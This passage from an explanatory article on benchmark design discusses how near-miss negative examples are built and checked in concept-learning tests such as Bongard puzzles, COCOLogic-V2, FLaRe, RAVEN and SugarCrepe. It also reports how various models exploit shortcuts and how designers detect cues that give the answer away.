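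A designer could remove the first difference by running the loop on the model itself. The model would output a rule, a program would search for a world where that rule and the planted rule disagree, and the model would receive that world and output another rule. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) links the synthesis method to query learning, which similarly refines an initial guess with counterexamples. However, each model would then receive different examples, which would make scores harder to compare.

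### How the models did

Batzoglou sorted each wrong answer into a YES-failure, where the formula doesn't match every YES world, or a NO-failure, where it matches a NO world. The last column of the table shows NO-failures as a share of NO-failures and correct answers combined. Newer models have replaced most of those listed.

| Model | Correct | YES-failure | NO-failure | NO-failures as a share of NO-failures and correct answers |
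|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82.5% | 17.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 23.0% | 7.0% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.0% | 31.0% | 14.0% | 20% |
| Grok 4.3 | 46.0% | 34.0% | 20.0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 41.5% | 43.0% | 14.5% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.0% | 39.0% | 27.0% | 44% |
| Hermes 4 | 2.5% | 84.0% | 13.0% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 0.5% | 92.5% | 6.0% | 92% |

The last column is meant to show how often a formula that matched all the YES worlds also matched a NO world. It is exact if the scoring program checks the YES worlds first, but Batzoglou does not state the order. If the program checks the NO worlds first, some of the NO-failures also failed a YES world, and the true shares are lower. The difference is probably small, because the labels in a NO world come from a rival that matches all the YES worlds. A formula that reproduces those labels is likely to be that rival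 or a similar formula.

On this reading, GPT-5.2 gave rules that fitted the YES worlds in 166 problems, and a NO world ruled out only one of those rules. Grok 4.3's rules fitted the YES worlds in 132 problems, and the NO worlds ruled out 40 of them. For GPT-4o, the NO worlds ruled out 12 of the 13 rules that fitted the YES worlds, so almost all of those rules were shortcuts. The traps therefore work on some models. Scoring only the YES worlds would have raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 34% to 61%.

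Most failures were still YES-failures. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Batzoglou notes that YES worlds outnumber NO worlds by about four to one and that the failures divide in roughly the same proportion. Batzoglou concludes that the models have no particular weakness with either kind of evidence. This comparison is hard to interpret because it takes a good formula to match a YES world's labels, while even a bad formula can pass a NO world by failing to match its labels. For example, GPT-4o's formulas disagreed with the labels of a NO world on an average of 3.8 objects, the highest figure of any model, compared with 3.2 for GPT-5.2, because GPT-4o's formulas were mostly wrong everywhere.

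The names of the properties and relations seem to matter little. In a pilot with 30 problems, 10 of them contrastive, Batzoglou replaced P, Q, R and S with made-up words. Gemini 3 Pro went from 12 correct answers to 10, and GPT-5.2 went from 20 to 22.

### Passing without the planted rule

Correct answers in the contrastive task often differ from the planted rule. In one problem, the planted rule was the one described earlier, in which x leads by an R-arrow and then an S-arrow to an object that is both P and Q. Gemini 3.5 Flash left out Q, and its answer passed. The generator is supposed to guard against this kind of mutant. A NO world with labels from that mutant would have ruled out the answer, but the problem didn't contain one.

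Other answers have even less in common with the planted rule. In another problem, the planted rule used P, Q and relation S. GPT-5.2 answered "x has an outgoing R-arrow or is Q", and Grok 4 answered "x has an outgoing R-arrow or is P". Both answers passed, although relation R does not appear in the planted rule.

To find out how common this is, Batzoglou tested the correct answers on new worlds that the planted rule had labelled. For comparison, the benchmark also has a fully labelled task, with no NO worlds, in which the planted rule labels every world. Correct answers at most one symbol longer than the planted formula matched new worlds 77% to 98% of the time in the fully labelled task, depending on the model, but matched new YES worlds only about 7% to 17% of the time in the contrastive task.

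Part of this gap comes from the YES worlds. In the fully labelled task, the generator keeps a list of about 1,500 rival formulas and accepts a new world only if it eliminates at least one remaining rival. In the contrastive task, the generator has to leave a few rivals for the NO worlds to eliminate. Batzoglou acknowledges that this produces YES worlds that simple formulas can match more easily. The NO worlds then eliminate the listed rivals but leave many unlisted ones, as the miniature problem showed. Answers identical to the planted formula also raise the fully labelled figures somewhat, since they match every new world by construction.

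Scores on one family of planted rules depended heavily on the task. These rules say that there is an object with a certain property, and that every object it has an arrow to has a second property and also has an arrow from x. When Batzoglou counted only answers of reasonable length, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of these problems in the fully labelled task, but each solved more than 80% in the contrastive task. The two tasks use different worlds, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it would be strange if the models had found these rules in the contrastive task and never in the fully labelled one.

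For these reasons, the 82.5% for GPT-5.2 measures how often it found some formula that separates the YES worlds from the NO worlds, not how often it found the concept.

### Formula size

Batzoglou measures the size of a formula by its number of nodes, which is roughly its number of symbols. Planted rules in the contrastive task have 12 to 18 nodes. For one planted rule of 16 nodes, GPT-5.2 returned a correct formula of 539 nodes. This formula was a long series of cases, each of which tested for some peculiarity of the worlds in the prompt and selected objects accordingly. If we count only answers with at most 25 nodes more than the planted rule, GPT-5.2's score drops from 82.5% to 73.0%. The later GPT-5.4 scores 76.0% on this stricter count.

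In the March 2026 version of the paper, GPT-5.2's correct answers to the fully labelled task matched new worlds 88.7% of the time if they were at most one node longer than the planted rule, and 14.7% of the time if they were longer than that. Harder problems might produce longer answers, so Batzoglou also compared correct answers to the same problem. After exact copies of the planted rule were excluded, 42 problems had both a short and a long correct answer. The short answers matched new worlds 86% of the time and the long ones 9.9%.

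The same comparison shows a much smaller effect in the contrastive task. Across 167 problems with at least two correct answers, the shortest correct answer matched new YES worlds 6.2% of the time and the longest 3.0%. After Batzoglou adjusted for the model and the problem, each extra node was associated with a drop of about a quarter of a percentage point in the match rate. Even the short answers do poorly here, so a limit on length isn't enough. It would exclude a formula with 539 nodes but not "x has an outgoing R-arrow or is Q", which has eight.

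A tester can therefore use size as a warning sign when few short rival rules fit the labels, but needs new worlds when many do, as in the contrastive task.

### The missing comparison

Batzoglou reports no run in which the models received the YES worlds without the NO worlds, so we don't know how much the NO worlds changed the answers.

GPT-5.2's single NO-failure has at least two possible explanations. The model may have considered a shortcut, noticed that it matched a NO world, and looked for another rule. Or it may have tended to return formulas that the generator had not listed as rivals, and these would not have matched the NO worlds even if the model had never seen those worlds. The second explanation is plausible for at least some answers, since a formula with hundreds of nodes is unlikely to agree by chance with a short rival on every object. The generator ensures that some shortcuts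 survive the YES worlds, but this doesn't show how often a given model would choose one.

The weaker models' NO-failures are easier to interpret. When Grok 4.3 returned a formula that matched a NO world, the prompt contained the evidence against that formula and the model failed to act on it. But its 92 correct answers, like GPT-5.2's, don't show whether it avoided shortcuts because of the NO worlds or would have avoided them anyway. A second run without the NO worlds would test this.

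## Building negatives by small changes to positives

A designer can build negatives by slightly changing something that makes an item positive and checking that the result falls outside the concept. This is simpler than building negatives from surviving shortcuts because it requires only the concept, not a list of rules that the learner might adopt. Researchers have applied this method to the conditions of a logical rule, the symbols in a string, and the descriptions of photographs.

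### Flipping one condition of a rule

Steinmann and colleagues derive the near misses in COCOLogic-V2 from its ten rules. They first rewrite each rule as a list of alternatives, each stating which objects a picture must and must not contain. A picture is positive if it fits any alternative. They then flip one condition in one alternative, so that "a cup" becomes "no cup" or the reverse.

The rule "Double Serving" requires exactly two of three things: a bottle, a cup and a pizza. It has three alternatives:

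- a bottle and a cup, but no pizza
- a bottle and a pizza, but no cup
- a cup and a pizza, but no bottle

The three positive combinations have three conditions each, so there are nine possible single flips. These flips produce only four different combinations, which are the four near-miss types: a bottle alone, a cup alone, a pizza alone, or all three together. The remaining combination, with none of the three objects, takes two flips to reach.

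A test of this rule needs both the pictures with one object and the pictures with all three, because the shortcut "at least two of the three" wrongly accepts only the pictures with three objects, and "one or two of the three" wrongly accepts only those with one.

Flipping a condition doesn't always produce a negative. The rule "Empty Seat" is satisfied by either "a couch and no person" or "a chair and no person". Flipping "a couch" in the first gives "no couch and no person", but a photograph of an empty chair fits that description and is still a positive. Steinmann and colleagues therefore require that near miss to have no chair either. For rules that count objects, they change the number instead, so if a rule requires exactly three cups, the near misses have one or two cups, or at least four.

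A single flip can also change a picture completely. The giraffe on a plain, earlier an example of a far negative, has neither a seat nor a person. That puts it one flip away from an empty couch, so under this procedure it counts as a near miss for "Empty Seat". "Either Dog or Car" has the same problem on a larger scale. Its near misses are pictures with both a dog and a car and pictures with neither. Steinmann and colleagues list 481 training pictures with both and 113,190 with neither.

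The near-miss score is an average over types, which keeps common types from dominating it but gives very rare types equal weight. Two of the four near-miss types for "Surf Trip" have only three test pictures each, so one wrong answer on either type changes the rule's near-miss score by about eight percentage points.

### Perception and the choice of predictor

Most systems that Steinmann and colleagues tested on the full dataset work in two steps. One part first estimates which objects a picture contains, and a predictor then turns that list into a yes or no for each rule. A linear predictor gives every object a weight, adds up the weights of the objects present, and compares the total with a threshold. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, can also respond to combinations of objects.

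| Source of the object list | Predictor | Balanced accuracy | Positives accepted | Near misses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions | MLP | 86.5% | 92.2% | 27.1% |
| Mask R-CNN, an object detector | MLP | 92.1% | 92.9% | 48.5% |
| True object labels | Linear | 94.0% | 96.0% | 44.1% |
| True object labels | MLP | 99.6% | 99.6% | 94.3% |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on all negatives, near and far. The last two rows have almost the same balanced accuracy, but they differ by 50 points in the near-miss column.

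The linear predictor fails because it cannot represent some of the rules, however many negatives it sees. One such rule is "exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza". The predictor must accept a bottle with a cup but reject all three together, so adding a pizza has to lower the total. By the same argument, adding a bottle has to lower it too. Removing the bottle from a bottle and a cup therefore raises the total, so the predictor also accepts a cup alone, a near miss that it should reject. Other objects in the picture may help it a little, but it cannot apply the rule from these three alone.

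With CLIP, a linear predictor rejects 28.1% of near misses and an MLP rejects 27.1%, so the choice of predictor makes almost no difference. The weak point is perception. A near miss often differs from a positive in a single object, so failing to detect one cup is enough to produce the wrong answer, while a far negative can still be rejected after several such mistakes. A shortage of training examples is probably not the cause, because Steinmann and colleagues aimed to include at least 500 pictures of each near-miss type in the training set.

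They describe near-miss scores below 50% as no better than random guessing, which is slightly too harsh. The CLIP system with an MLP accepts 92% of the positives and 73% of the near misses, so it does tell them apart to some degree. A system that guessed would accept both at the same rate, so its accuracies on positives and near misses would average 50% however often it answered yes. That average is 60% for the CLIP system and 70% for the linear predictor with true labels.

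### Testing for a bias towards "no"

The same correction matters for the small version of the benchmark, which gives a model 8 positive and 16 negative pictures per rule. Most of the negatives are near misses. A vision-language model first writes a rule, then sees each test picture separately, together with the rule it wrote, and answers yes or no. Each rule in the benchmark has 20 positive and 20 negative test pictures.

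GPT-5.5 rejected 74.3% of the near misses and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 80.5%, far more than most systems in the table above. But both also accepted fewer positives, so they may simply have tended to answer no. We can check this by using the published scores to calculate how often each model answered yes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives, so doubling it and subtracting the accuracy on positives gives the accuracy on all negatives. We can then calculate the share of yes answers from the two accuracies.

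| Model | Balanced accuracy | Positives accepted | Negatives rejected (estimate) | Yes answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.1% | 56.3% | 79.9% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.8% | 78.3% | 71.3% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.5% | 65.9% | 85.1% | 40.4% |

Half the test pictures are positive, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered yes less than half the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered yes slightly more than half the time. This bias explains only part of the near-miss scores. A model that ignored the pictures and answered yes 38.2% of the time would reject 61.8% of near misses and accept 38.2% of positives. GPT-5.5 did better by 12 points on near misses and 18 points on positives. Claude Opus 4.7 beat the corresponding figures by 21 and 25 points.

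For comparison, one small network trained on the same 24 pictures per rule rejected 69.8% of near misses and accepted 31.6% of positives. The two rates average 50.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so its near-miss score comes almost entirely from rejecting most pictures of either kind.

This lean toward rejection has at least two possible causes. The model may write a rule that is too narrow, such as one that includes buses but omits trains, which rejects every near miss but also many positives. Or it may write a good rule and then miss a small traffic light in the test picture. The scores can't separate these causes, but a tester could by giving the model the true rule and having it classify the test pictures again. Steinmann and colleagues report that Claude wrote the exact rule for "Signal and Ride", which requires a traffic light and one of bicycle, bus or train, but wrote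 a related, imprecise rule for "Double Serving".

The examples contained enough information for most rules. A program search with access to the true object labels reached 89.2% balanced accuracy from the same 24 pictures. The search reached 72.3% when a vision-language model, Gemma 4, supplied the object lists. Newer models have since replaced all the vision-language models in this comparison.

### Cues outside the rule

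Flipping conditions can only target shortcuts that involve those conditions. The first version of COCOLogic put each picture in exactly one class, and Steinmann and colleagues found that a bowl alone was enough to predict the class "Unlikely Breakfast Guests". In the second version, they allowed a picture to satisfy several rules at once, partly to reduce such cues.

The water cue they concede for "Surf Trip" shows a different limit of flipping conditions. If a system accepts any picture with water, a near miss with three people and one surfboard at the beach will expose it. But a system might require both water and equal numbers of people and surfboards. Only a positive without water, such as a surfer carrying a board across a car park, could expose that rule as too narrow, and flipping conditions never produces one.

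### Random edits to strings

When the items are strings of symbols, a designer can edit the positives directly. Butoi and colleagues did this for 18 formal languages in a benchmark called FLaRe. Half the time, their generator proposes a random string as a negative. Otherwise, it generates one by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in a positive string, with small numbers of edits much more likely than large ones. A program then checks whether the proposed string belongs to the language, and if it does, the generator proposes another.

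Checking the label of each edited string is essential because many edits leave it unchanged. The language "First" contains every string of 0s and 1s that starts with a 1, so replacing any later symbol gives another positive. In "Parity", which contains the strings with an odd number of 1s, replacing any symbol changes the label. Every negative in Parity is one edit away from some positive, so a random negative is as close to a positive as an edited one.

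Butoi and colleagues trained small networks of about 64,000 parameters on strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 500. They used three architectures: the simple recurrent network, the LSTM and the transformer. The first two read a string one symbol at a time and update a memory, while the transformer is the architecture most language models use. The table gives the accuracy of the best of 40 training runs on some of the languages.

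| Language | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "01" repeated any number of times | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets of two kinds, up to three deep | 82% | 100% | 98% |
| Cycle Navigation | 93% | 93% | 93% |

The recurrent networks did better on most languages. The transformer had the highest average accuracy on only three: Majority (more 1s than 0s), Even Pairs (roughly, strings that begin and end with the same symbol) and First. The networks were tiny and had to handle strings over ten times as long as those they trained on, so we can't infer from these results how a large language model would do.

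To see whether near misses caused the errors, Butoi and colleagues measured each negative's edit distance, the smallest number of edits that would turn it into a positive. This can be smaller than the number of edits the generator made, because one edit may undo another. They looked at the transformer's results on 50 new negatives for the repeated "01" and balanced brackets languages. The transformer did worse on strings closer to the language, and worst on those around one or two edits away. The training set had contained many negatives this close.

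Cycle Navigation is a clearer case of a shortcut that near misses failed to remove. Each string lists moves to the left or right around a ring of five positions and ends with a digit for the final position. All three architectures had difficulty rejecting negatives that had the right format but the wrong digit. Larger networks, more training data and more edited negatives did not fix this. A network that checked only the format would still classify every positive and every malformed string correctly, so an accuracy of 93% is weak evidence that a network has learned to track the position.

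Random edits aren't designed to expose any particular shortcut, and the smallest edits can fail to expose an obvious one. In FLaRe's language of copied strings, such as 001#001, a natural shortcut is to check only that the two halves have the same length and the same number of 1s. No single edit can expose this shortcut. Replacing a 0 or 1 changes the number of 1s in one half, inserting or deleting one changes the length, and any edit involving # breaks the format, so the shortcut correctly rejects all the resulting strings. It takes two edits to produce a string like 001#010, which the shortcut wrongly accepts. A designer testing for this shortcut should build such strings deliberately, because the generator favours single edits and will produce few of them.

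### Changing part of a visual concept

Photographs are harder to edit than strings, so designers usually change the description of the concept and look for pictures that match the new description. *Bongard-HOI* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) builds Bongard-style puzzles from photographs of people interacting with objects. The negatives keep the object but change the action. If the concept is "washing a dog", they show people walking or feeding dogs, so a solver cannot succeed by recognising dogs.

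The solver only has to classify a query picture. The best-known learning methods of the time did little better than chance, with a leading one at 55.8%, while people averaged 91.4%. Jiang and colleagues also built a system around a detector trained on every interaction in the benchmark, including those in the test puzzles. The system listed the interactions found in the positives, removed any also found in the negatives, and chose the most common one left. It scored 62.5%. This method uses negative examples directly, but it is fragile because the system discards the right answer if the detector wrongly finds it in even one negative.

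Negatives that change only the action can't rule out a rule that ignores the object. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer et al., 2025) reports that a system given the concept "carry surfboard" settled on "holding", with no mention of the surfboard. Rejecting "holding" requires a negative in which someone holds something else, but the benchmark excludes such negatives by requiring a surfboard in every picture. With 100 example pictures instead of 20, the system found a program that named the surfboard.

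In *Bongard-OpenWorld*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) allowed any part of the concept to change. They started from short descriptions such as "animals are running" and asked ChatGPT to rewrite each as ten descriptions that only partly overlapped with it. Annotators chose from these and searched the web for matching pictures. ChatGPT also added distracting details to the descriptions of the positives, so that the positives would have less in common by accident.

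Wu and colleagues then chose the query pictures to defeat solvers that rely on overall resemblance. They used CLIP, which represents each picture as a point in a space where similar pictures lie close together. From the candidates for the positive query, they picked the one farthest from the average of the positives, and they chose the negative query in a similar way. The best system in 2023, a trained few-shot learner, scored 64.0%. GPT-4 scored 63.8% from captions of the pictures, and GPT-4V scored 54.0% from the pictures themselves. People scored 91.0%.

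### Newer results on Bongard puzzles

In 2025, Wüst and colleagues compared two ways of using several open vision-language models. In the first, the model looked at all the pictures and wrote a rule. In one case it proposed "contains candle or candles", although one of the negatives also contained candles. The intended rule required both candles and a birthday cake.

In the second, called a vision-language program, the model only lists the objects, properties and actions in each picture. A search program then combines these into rules using "and", "or" and "not", and keeps the one that fits the most labelled pictures. The results below are balanced accuracies.

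| Model | Bongard-HOI, model alone | Bongard-HOI, with search | Bongard-OpenWorld, model alone | Bongard-OpenWorld, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 60.5% | 77.7% | 59.2% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.0% | 74.5% | 68.5% | 66.3% |

The gain comes mainly from the search. When Wüst and colleagues gave the same lists back to the models and asked for a rule, InternVL3-8B stayed at 60.5% on Bongard-HOI and Qwen3-VL-30B fell to 60.2%. The search tests every candidate rule against every picture, which the models apparently did not do reliably on their own.

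On the first COCOLogic, GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 78.5%, and a version that combined some reasoning with the search scored 84.3%. The negatives in this test were pictures from the other classes, so few of them may have been near misses. Each figure comes from a single run over ten tasks, so the difference is uncertain.

The form of the answer affects these scores as much as the choice of negatives. *Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) uses generated photographs to illustrate abstract concepts from the classic puzzles, such as arrows pointing the same way or different ways. The open model InternVL2.5 chose the right concept 91% of the time from two options and 57% of the time from 16. It scored 50%, which is chance, when assigning a new picture to one side or the other. In the multiple-choice tasks, the wrong options came from other puzzles, so the model could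 often eliminate them with a rough idea of the topic and never had to reject a rule that was nearly right.

In *RuleForge*, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) found an even larger gap with a much newer model. They generated over 100,000 puzzles from simple drawn shapes. When a rule joins two conditions, the positives meet both and the close negatives meet only one, so neither condition alone separates positives from negatives. The generator also discards puzzles in which a simple count, such as the number of objects, would separate them.

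On 3,500 puzzles with combined rules, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol picked the right rule from a list 84.1% of the time but stated it correctly only 5.3% of the time. A small language model graded the statements and disagreed with human graders on 6% of a sample, so the true figure could be around twice as high, which would still be far below 84.1%. Xu and colleagues do not break down the wrong statements, so we can't tell how often GPT-6-Sol named just one of the two conditions, the shortcut that the near misses should have ruled out.

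Models do better on Bongard's original drawings. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) asked models to state the rule for each of 99 original problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44, and 51 when it could also write and test small programs. People in an earlier study solved 47 on average.

These puzzles have been in print for over half a century, so a model may have seen the answers. Langenfeld and colleagues tested for this by swapping the positives and negatives, and Claude's accuracy rose only from 83.5% to 83.8%. They conclude that memorisation does not fully explain the results. This evidence is weak because the model received the rule and only had to use it to classify pictures. A model that remembered the rules for both sides of a puzzle would also classify accurately after the swap.

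### Cost, coverage and labelling errors

| Procedure | Main cost | Shortcuts it can target | Labelling risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a condition (COCOLogic-V2) | Finding pictures for rare combinations | Rules that drop or alter a stated condition | Objects missing from the annotations |
| Edit strings (FLaRe) | A program that checks membership | Whatever the random edits happen to hit | Low if the program is correct |
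| Change the action (Bongard-HOI) | Checking photographs by hand | Rules that mention only the object | Actions that overlap |
| Rewrite the description (Bongard-OpenWorld) | Web searches and manual checks | Rules that cover part of the concept | Pictures that don't match the description |
| Draw the scene (RuleForge) | Writing a generator and a checker for every rule | Each half of a combined rule, and simple counts | Faulty answer options |

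Edited strings take the least work to produce once the checking program exists, but the method fails when nearly every string belongs to the language, because the generator keeps producing positives and discarding them. Among the visual procedures, flipping conditions gives the designer the most control, because each near-miss type corresponds to a known change in the rule. But this method needs a collection in which someone has already labelled every relevant object. For the small version of COCOLogic-V2, Steinmann and colleagues also selected the pictures by hand to make sure the labels were right.

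Near misses make labelling errors more likely, since the label often depends on one detail. In Bongard-HOI, a person eating a carrot is usually holding it too, so a picture labelled "eat carrot" is a bad negative for "hold carrot". Scratching a cat also looks much like petting one. Jiang and colleagues merged such actions, then gave every test puzzle to three people and discarded the 2.5% or so that none of them solved. Humans scored 91.4% on the remaining puzzles, or about 89% if the discarded ones are counted as failures.

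Wüst and colleagues found more serious errors in Bongard-OpenWorld. One puzzle about tomato dishes has a tomato dish among its negatives. In another, the concept is a gift box with a pink ribbon, but the ribbons in both query pictures are white. They do not estimate how common such errors are. They suggest that their search helped less on this benchmark because it looks for a rule that fits every label, including the wrong ones, and that rule then fails on the query. A model that writes a looser rule can ignore a mislabelled picture, so on puzzles like these, a learner that tries to exclude every negative may score worse than one that doesn't.

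Generated pictures still need checking. Two reviewers examined the images for Bongard-RWR+ and agreed on 77% of them, and Pawlonka and colleagues discarded 30.2% of the images. When they put rejected images back into a test with two pictures per side, the accuracy of the four models fell by 4 to 9 points on average.

In RuleForge, a program decides whether each drawn scene satisfies the rule, which makes the picture labels much more reliable. The answer options are less reliable because a language model proposed the incorrect ones. Xu and colleagues checked 1,000 of about 22,800 test puzzles by hand and found an ambiguous or invalid option in 34, which they corrected. At that rate, roughly 740 of the puzzles they did not check by hand would contain such an option.

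## Checking that the negatives do not add a shortcut of their own

Designers usually make negatives differently from positives, and the difference can be visible in the images. Suppose a designer in the world of coloured shapes draws every red square directly but makes each near miss by editing a red square, and the editing program leaves a thin grey outline. The rule "no grey outline" now fits every label. A learner that finds this rule will reject every red circle and blue square in the test and get a perfect near-miss score without having learned anything about colour or shape. Like the bowl in the first version of COCOLogic, the outline predicts the label without being part of the intended rule. Adding more negatives from the same program would only make the outline a more reliable cue.

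### Answer options that give the answer away

RAVEN, a collection of visual puzzles from 2019, had this problem in its answer options. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of drawings with the last one missing. Attributes such as shape, size and colour change along the rows according to hidden rules, and the solver picks the missing drawing from eight options. The generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer.

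A four-option version shows the flaw. If the right answer is a large red square, the wrong options could be a small red square, a large blue square and a large red circle. Three of the four options are large, three are red and three are square. A solver can therefore find the answer without looking at the grid, by picking the most common size, color and shape. Networks that saw only RAVEN's options scored far above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight options.

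The generator for I-RAVEN, a repaired version of RAVEN, starts with the right answer and adds a copy with one attribute changed. It then copies both options with a second attribute changed, and copies all four with a third changed. With the coloured shapes, this produces all eight objects. Four are large, four are red and four are square, so neither value of any attribute is more common than the other. Networks that saw only these options fell to roughly chance level.

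I-RAVEN's repair makes some of the negatives easier to reject. All seven wrong options in RAVEN differed from the right answer in only one attribute, but just three do in I-RAVEN. Those three are still enough to detect a solver that ignores any one of the changed attributes.

The right answer can also stand out by being unusual. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) discusses TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Picking the odd one out of its four options worked well, so the test's makers released a version with two options. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model on the options alone, and it still chose correctly 83% of the time.

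### Captions edited by rule

Some tests of vision-language models show a photograph with two captions, one true and one slightly altered to make it false. Until 2023, most benchmarks used programs to make the false captions by replacing a word, swapping two words or shuffling the whole caption. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that these programs often produced nonsense, such as "The grass is eating the horse." They tried two models that read only the captions, one to judge plausibility and one to check grammar. On nine of ten benchmark tasks, a text-only model beat all 17 versions of CLIP they tested.

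SugarCrepe built its own benchmark, of the same name, by having ChatGPT write fluent false captions and removing by hand any that were true of the photograph. It then discarded caption pairs until the two text-only models preferred the true caption no more often than the false one.

The new benchmark also changed the assessment of NegCLIP, a method that trains CLIP to tell true captions from false captions generated by rules. The table compares NegCLIP with CLIP trained on the same photographs without such negatives.

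| Negatives used in training | Negatives in the test | Accuracy, rule-made test | Accuracy, SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One item replaced | 77.1% | 84.8% |
| One item replaced | One item replaced | 94.5% | 88.3% |
| None | Two items swapped | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Two items swapped | Two items swapped | 94.5% | 76.2% |

Training on the negatives added 17 and 26 points on the rule-made tests, but only 4 and 5 on SugarCrepe. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that NegCLIP had learned to exploit patterns that the rules left in the negatives. Some of the difference might instead arise because SugarCrepe's negatives were of an unfamiliar kind. The clearest case is a version trained on captions with "no" or "not" inserted. Its accuracy on such captions rose from 61.2% to 99.5%, while its SugarCrepe scores barely changed.

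SugarCrepe turned out to have cues of its own. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a captioning model and then tested it without the photographs. It chose the true caption 82.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for a standard CLIP model that was given them. Hsieh and colleagues had used a grammar model as a filter, which removed only the cues that this model could detect. The grammar model scored 52.7% on the finished benchmark, but two related models scored about 68% and another language model scored 79.5%.

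Rule-made negatives are still in use because repairing them takes a lot of resources. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the problem but still makes negatives by replacing one element of a caption, on the grounds that SugarCrepe's full procedure is not feasible at the paper's scale.

### Sentences written to order

People also leave patterns in the negatives they write on request. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to add "not". In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), the premise is about a woman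 selling bamboo sticks, and in the contradiction she is not taking money for them.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a network on the hypotheses without the premises. It scored 69.0% on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for a baseline that always gives the most common label. It also beat that baseline on five of the nine other datasets they tried.

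Language models can leave stronger cues in the examples they write than people do. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three older models, including GPT-4, essentially the same instructions as the crowd workers. Classifiers that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the models' sentences, compared with 72% on the human ones. GPT-4 often contradicted a premise by saying that people were swimming, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set of about 134,000 pairs built from its sentences.

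### Train a classifier on part of the input

A designer can look for such marks by hiding the information needed to apply the concept and training a classifier to predict the labels from what remains. This means hiding the photograph for captions, and hiding colour and shape for the coloured shapes while leaving the outline, the background and the order of the items. If the classifier predicts the labels of new items better than chance, the negatives carry a cue of their own.

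Some cues become visible only across many examples, so prompting an existing model with the partial input can miss them. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, divide a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a language model on the text of four parts and test it on the fifth, rotating until every question has a score. Before training, their model scored about the same on two visual benchmarks, 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

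Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026) probably missed a linguistic cue in *Auto-Comp* because they relied on a prompted language model to check for one. In one of their tests, the true caption might be "a red cube and a blue sphere", and the 15 negatives use every other combination of the same objects and colours. The model scored 6.5%, about chance, without the picture, and they concluded that the captions contained no linguistic cues. But the true caption never repeats an object or a colour, while 12 of the negatives do, such as "a red cube and a red sphere". A classifier that learned to reject captions with repeats would have only four left and could score 25% by guessing among them.

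Once the check finds a cue, the designer can rewrite the affected items or remove them. Brown and colleagues recommend comparing any removal with random removal of the same number of items. When they removed 54% of VSI-Bench using hand-written filters for predictable answers, one trained model's advantage from seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random removal left it at 12.4. They also recommend repeating the check after each round, since removing some items can make others predictable.

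### Edit positives without changing their label

If only the negatives go through the editing program, any sign of editing predicts the label. The designer can break this link by also editing some positives in ways that keep them positive. For example, if the program leaves a grey outline, resizing a red square gives another red square with that outline. The designer also needs some negatives without the outline, so that it is equally common among positives and negatives.

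Such edits also expose learners that reject anything altered. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a picture of brown grass. A version of CLIP trained on near-miss captions correctly gave "brown grass" a higher match score (0.152) than "blue grass" (0.143). But it gave "chestnut grass", which is also true, only 0.134. A test without that third caption would have missed the error. Contrast sets, which group a test item with small edits of it, can include both edits that change the correct answer and edits that preserve it.

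### Balance length and word frequency

Length is an easy cue to overlook. Some of SugarCrepe's negatives are longer than the true caption because they add an object to it. A language model calculates a caption's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, so longer captions tend to score lower. When Udandarao and colleagues chose the more probable caption, they were right on 92.0% of these items.

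With a correction for length, the same method was right on only 16.3%. Because there are only two captions, choosing the less probable one would be right 83.7% of the time. A partial-input score far below chance is therefore as much of a warning as one far above it.

Swapping words within a caption keeps the length and vocabulary the same. In Auto-Comp's simplest test, the negative for "a red cube and a blue sphere" is "a blue cube and a red sphere". The prompted language model scored 51.2% on such pairs, where chance is 50%. But a swapped caption can still differ from the original in plausibility. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, the captioning model that Udandarao and colleagues tested without photographs scored between 74% and 78%.

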